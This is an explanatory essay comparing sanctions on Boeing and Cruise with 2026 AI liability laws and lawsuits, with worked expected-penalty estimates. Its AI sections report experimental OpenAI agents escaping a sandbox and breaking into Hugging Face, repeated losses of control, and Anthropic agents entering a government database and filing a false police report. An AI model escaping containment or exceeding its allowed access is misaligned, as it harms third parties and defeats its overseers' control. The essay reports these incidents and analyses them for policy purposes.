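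Even a 2% chance of losing $19 billion from a grounding is an expected loss of $380 million, more than Boeing saved on training. A large enough sanction therefore existed before the crashes, but it didn't deter Boeing. The decision-makers may have thought that a crash was almost impossible, or that they wouldn't personally bear the loss. A larger penalty wouldn't correct the first mistake.

The experience did not make Boeing careful in everything it did. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing factory workers had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar planes the next day. Less than three weeks later, it allowed them to return after inspections but forbade Boeing to build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.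 The limit restrained Boeing less than it might seem, because the company built fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because of its own quality checks and a seven-week strike.

### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was competing with Alphabet's Waymo to run driverless taxis. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Within about a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the state's request to halve its fleet.

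On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped operating driverless cars across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

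The fines came much later. A California regulator imposed a fine of $112,500 in June 2024, the federal road safety agency one of $1.5 million in September, and federal prosecutors one of $500,000 in November. All three were for what Cruise had told officials about the crash, not for putting the cars on the road. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

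Rivalry is a plausible reason for Cruise's rapid expansion, but the evidence is weaker than it is for Boeing. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. GM said it closed the service because expanding it would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Losing the permit made both the costs and the competition harder to manage, because Cruise had to keep paying its engineers while Waymo kept its permits and went on gaining customers.

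### Fines and lost permission compared

| Event | Sanction | Time after the event | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Grounding in the United States | 3 days | 20 months; total cost nearly $19 billion |
| | Criminal penalty | 22 months | $243.6 million |
| Panel failure, January 2024 | Grounding of 171 planes | 1 day | About 3 weeks |
| | Limit on production | 19 days | 38 planes a month until October 2025 |
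| | Proposed fines | 20 months | $3.1 million |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Suspension of permits | 22 days | Driverless service never resumed |
| | Three fines | 8 to 13 months | $2.1 million in total |

Officials took away permission to operate within days or weeks, while fines took 8 to 22 months. Boeing estimated that the grounding cost about 76 times as much as the criminal penalty, though the estimate includes compensation it might have owed airlines anyway. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by giving up robotaxis, so the three fines together came to less than one day of those savings.

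Losing permission to operate or sell a product hurts more partly because the cost grows with the product's value, as it does in a reactor shutdown. A company that rushed to release first and win customers from a rival may also lose them again while its product is off the market. This threat was stronger for Cruise than for Boeing, because a passenger in San Francisco could take a Waymo instead, while an airline that wanted to replace its MAX order would have had to wait years for an Airbus.

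Small fines can still be useful if they make companies tell the truth. California suspended Cruise partly because officials concluded that the company was misleading them, and American regulators approved the MAX without understanding what MCAS could do. But both companies concealed information despite the risk of a fine, so the penalties for concealment were evidently too small or too uncertain, or the people involved gave them too little thought.

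The other weakness of these sanctions is that they came after the harm. Boeing and Cruise both knew that regulators could stop them, and neither was careful enough to prevent the harm. These cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly regulators can take a product out of service than of whether the threat of removal makes a company delay a release.

Boeing's smallest MAX, the MAX 7, is one example of the effect on a launch. The engines' anti-icing system could overheat and damage the plane, and Boeing had asked the FAA for a temporary exemption to start deliveries before it had a permanent fix. In late January 2024, with the failed panel still in the news and senators objecting, Boeing withdrew the request. The MAX 7 was still waiting for approval at the end of 2025. No fine was involved, but Boeing needed permission to sell the plane and, after the accident, could no longer expect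 to get it without fixing the fault.

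## The penalties AI developers face in 2026

Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the MAX 7, but the laws that California, New York and the European Union have written for frontier AI models don't require developers to get approval before releasing one. The laws rely mainly on fines, many of which are for missing documents or broken promises, whether or not the model was safe.

### Fines in California, New York and the European Union

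California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

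The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties. The European Union's rules apply to a wider group of general-purpose models. The maximum fine, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, increases with the developer's revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Failing to publish or send a required document; making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; failing to report a critical incident; breaking the developer's own framework | The same four, and failing to register with the state | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, withholding information, refusing a measure the Commission requests, or denying it access to a model, in each case intentionally or negligently |
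| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; a new state office for registration | European Commission |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

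California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90% before the laws took effect. California lowered its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

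White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment signed in July 2026 moved the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The amendment did not change the fines for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*.

### Missing paperwork and unsafe releases

Neither state law sets a minimum amount of testing. Three of the four violations that both laws penalize concern documents, statements or reports. The fourth, a developer's failure to follow its own framework, can cover an unsafe release, because the framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

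How much this trigger restrains a developer depends on what the developer has promised. A developer that promised outside testers two weeks with a new model but gave them one has broken the law, while a developer that promised only "appropriate" testing and also gave them one week probably hasn't. This gives developers a reason to promise less. They may also change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer under pressure from a rival could lower its standard just before a launch and justify the change afterwards.

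The EU's rules come closer to punishing an unsafe release. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could fine a developer that negligently failed to do so, even if all its documents were in order. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

None of these fines goes to victims. The RAISE Act explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. But both state laws leave other legal duties in place, and California's attorney general relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in November.

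### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

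The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping and misusing other people's computers. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

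The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. There can be good reasons for this. Testers measuring how well a model can attack a computer network, for example, may learn little from a version that refuses to try. But without those safeguards, the sandbox and the people monitoring it have to prevent any harm. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

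### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then obstructed his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

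The case rests on two long-standing kinds of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. Public nuisance law lets a government act against a danger to the community as a whole. Neither claim requires him to show that OpenAI released the models.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This is an allegation that OpenAI hurried, but it doesn't identify a rival's launch as the reason. If the case continues, OpenAI may have to hand over records that show how it chose its testing schedule.

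The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the practices at issue, restore money that others lost, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control and fined both OpenAI entities named in the complaint for each, they would owe $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians who relied on it, a single defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

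Taking away profits could deter haste better than a fixed fine, because the sanction would grow with what the company gained. That gain is hard to calculate, because experimental models earn nothing in a sandbox. The state might argue that a safer sandbox would have delayed a later product by a month, and that OpenAI should surrender that month's profit. OpenAI could reply that the delay would have been only a few days, and it has most of the records needed to settle the question.

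OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. These steps may reduce the chance of another incident, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before the attack.

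Whether OpenAI has been singled out matters more for deterrence than for its guilt. An order that slowed only OpenAI would send business to its rivals. But a ruling that careless testing is a public nuisance would serve as a warning to those rivals too, and other states may follow California. A group of state attorneys general argued that the incident showed a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

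### What a rule about release would miss

The agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the models that ran them, so a fine for releasing an undertested model would not have applied. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report for each new model only when it deploys the model. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to an outsider, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

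Other parts of SB 53 apply earlier. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. It must not make misleading public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, although it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

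SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and accounts of the Hugging Face attack mention none of these. An incident can also qualify without such harm if a model deceives its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California might argue that the attack meets this definition, but it would have to prove each part. A developer that loses control of agents that break into another company could therefore argue that it need not report the incident within the law's 15 days.

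Penalizing developers only for releasing too early could make testing more dangerous, because a developer might respond by running a powerful model for longer in an unsafe sandbox. Suppose another month of tests would reduce expected harm after release by $20 million but carry a 3% chance of an escape that costs outsiders $1 billion. That risk adds $30 million of expected harm, so the extra tests would do more harm than good. If a better sandbox cut the chance of an escape to 0.5%, the added harm would fall to $5 million, and the tests would be worthwhile as long as the sandbox and the delay together cost less than $15 million.

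The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the related argument that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". In this case testing created an externality, although it is usually a way to reduce one.

### The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53

A dispute over OpenAI's released models shows how SB 53 works when a developer is accused of breaking a promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

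The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers in the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. The company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its work on serious risks.

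The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that became real in July, so the complaint is about more than labels. But a missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the underlying tests, and OpenAI published a good deal about how hard Astra was to monitor. If the attorney general sued and a court found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The Midas Project can't itself sue for the fine.

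### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a single lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as an attempt to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Like the state, the nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they seek only a court order.

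Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites incidents at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and agents that entered an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes the developers' warnings. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

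Unlike a penalty on one company, an order against all five would let each slow down without losing business to the others, although other developers could still gain. The nonprofits will find such an order hard to win. Private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the state, must show that they have lost money or property. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry because of harm that hasn't happened yet, or to decide which research is safe enough to continue. As of early December, the case had been open for less than a month.

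### Lawsuits over people hurt by chatbots

The lawsuits that deal most directly with how AI models are released concern ordinary users of ChatGPT. In the clearest example, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI shortened its tests of GPT-4o to beat Google. Smalley reported in November 2026 that OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

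The state of Florida is also suing OpenAI. The Attorney General's June announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing warnings from its own staff. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* reports the further claim that OpenAI's leaders put commercial benefits above users' safety. Florida is suing Sam Altman personally as well, and executives might think harder about a release date if they expected to pay with their own money.

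By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone. They accuse it of hurting children and deceiving adults, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging paranoia. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

Officials can also put pressure on a developer without going to court. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, who were reviewing OpenAI's plans to change its finances and governance, raised the danger to children with its board. Bonta called Raine's death "avoidable" and said OpenAI should verify users' ages. A company that wants a favourable review has a reason to listen, even if nobody has proved wrongdoing.

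Together these cases could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. They are most likely to change how it tests for harm to users, because users are the ones suing. They do less to encourage it to prevent cyberattacks on people who don't use its products.

### Bills to extend liability

Two proposals in Congress would help people outside the company. One is a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

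Hawley had explained the idea at a Senate hearing the day before. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A developer could be reckless if it skipped a test after its own staff had warned that agents might escape, but might only be negligent if it ran the usual tests in a hurry.

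Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. An agent can break into a computer even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would avoid arguments about intent and recklessness. He also said that courts could adapt existing law on injuries and deceptive business practices.

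The second proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties often have the weakest claims now because a stranger who loses money in a cyberattack, unlike a customer, usually has no contract to rely on, and courts tend to limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Easier lawsuits would raise the expected penalty by making developers more likely to have to pay, even if the damages stayed the same.

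Neither proposal is likely to become law quickly. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. Several Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about liability. Bipartisan sponsorship and the incidents that led to the Hawley-Murphy bill improve its chances. A separate Senate draft, which would let the government block unsafe models, is competing for lawmakers' attention.

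### The White House Accord

The Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for more checks than SB 53 but has no fines. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call. The accord says each company is responsible for developing its technology safely.

The administration added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

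A company that misses these dates will owe nothing under the accord itself, and Gan's model gives little reason to expect companies to slow down. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, warned at the hearing against relying on voluntary promises that might prove "empty declarations".

But breaking a public promise can have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, a regulator could sue it for deception. If it wrote the audits into its framework under SB 53, skipping them could also lead to a fine. The accord may therefore be most useful as a source of promises that other laws can enforce, though a company can choose to promise very little.

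### Comparing the sanctions with a month's delay

SB 53 fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, or under 18 hours of revenue. For a developer with $24 billion in annual revenue, it is about 22 minutes of revenue. The largest possible EU fine on that developer would be $720 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

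Deterrence depends on how these amounts compare with the gain from releasing early. No reliable public figure exists for the cost of a month's delay, so this estimate uses made-up numbers. Suppose the developer sells $2 billion of AI services a month and spends half of its revenue on running them. A new model would raise sales by 10%, so a month's delay loses $100 million in profit. The delay also drives away customers who account for 2% of existing sales and stay with a rival for a year, which loses another $240 million and brings the total cost to $340 million.

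The last column of the table gives the chance of punishment that would make waiting the better choice. It is the *extra* chance caused by releasing early, because a sanction the developer would face anyway doesn't affect the decision.

| Sanction | Loss to the developer | Extra chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| A repeated violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | Not enough even if certain |
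| California's civil penalties, counting 80 incidents and two defendants | $0.4 million | Not enough even if certain |
| California's civil penalties, counting a million misled people | $2.5 billion | 14% |
| Maximum EU fine | $720 million | 47% |
| Surrender of the gain from releasing early | $340 million | 100% |
| Loss for 60 days of a model that brings in half of sales | About $1 billion | 34% |

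The result depends heavily on how many customers the developer would lose to rivals by waiting. If it lost none, waiting would cost only $100 million, and a 14% chance of the maximum EU fine would be enough to deter an early release. The state fines would still be far too small. As in the two-lab game, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from going first.

### Which large sanctions are likely

The EU's fine is the only one written for AI models that is large enough to matter to such a developer. But before imposing it, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The fine must also be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. A 47% chance of the maximum therefore seems much too high for a first case. If a developer expected a 10% chance of a fine of one-third of the maximum,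 the expected penalty would be $24 million, which wouldn't justify even three days' delay in the example.

State fines are easier to impose but may not last. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the White House had already issued an order to limit the effect of state AI laws, partly through Justice Department lawsuits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the senators' draft on unsafe models would override state AI laws more widely.

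California could win large penalties by counting the people misled, but these penalties punish deception. A developer could avoid them without running more tests, by describing its tests honestly or saying less about them. Damages for injured users are more likely, because many cases are already under way and companies often settle. The size of those damages is hard to predict, and a developer that launches this month may not know the result for years.

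Losing a product is the most credible of the large sanctions, because the federal government took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days in June 2026. In the example, 19 days without a model that brings in half of sales would cost about $310 million, slightly less than a month's delay would. OpenAI could face a similar loss if California won a court order restricting how the company develops or uses its models.

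The threat of a sanction gives a developer a reason to delay a release only if more testing makes the sanction less likely. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, not a rule about how thoroughly a developer must test. A developer that thinks officials would withdraw its model however carefully it tests may want to launch sooner and earn what it can first. It has a reason to wait for test results if it knows which ones would keep the model on sale.
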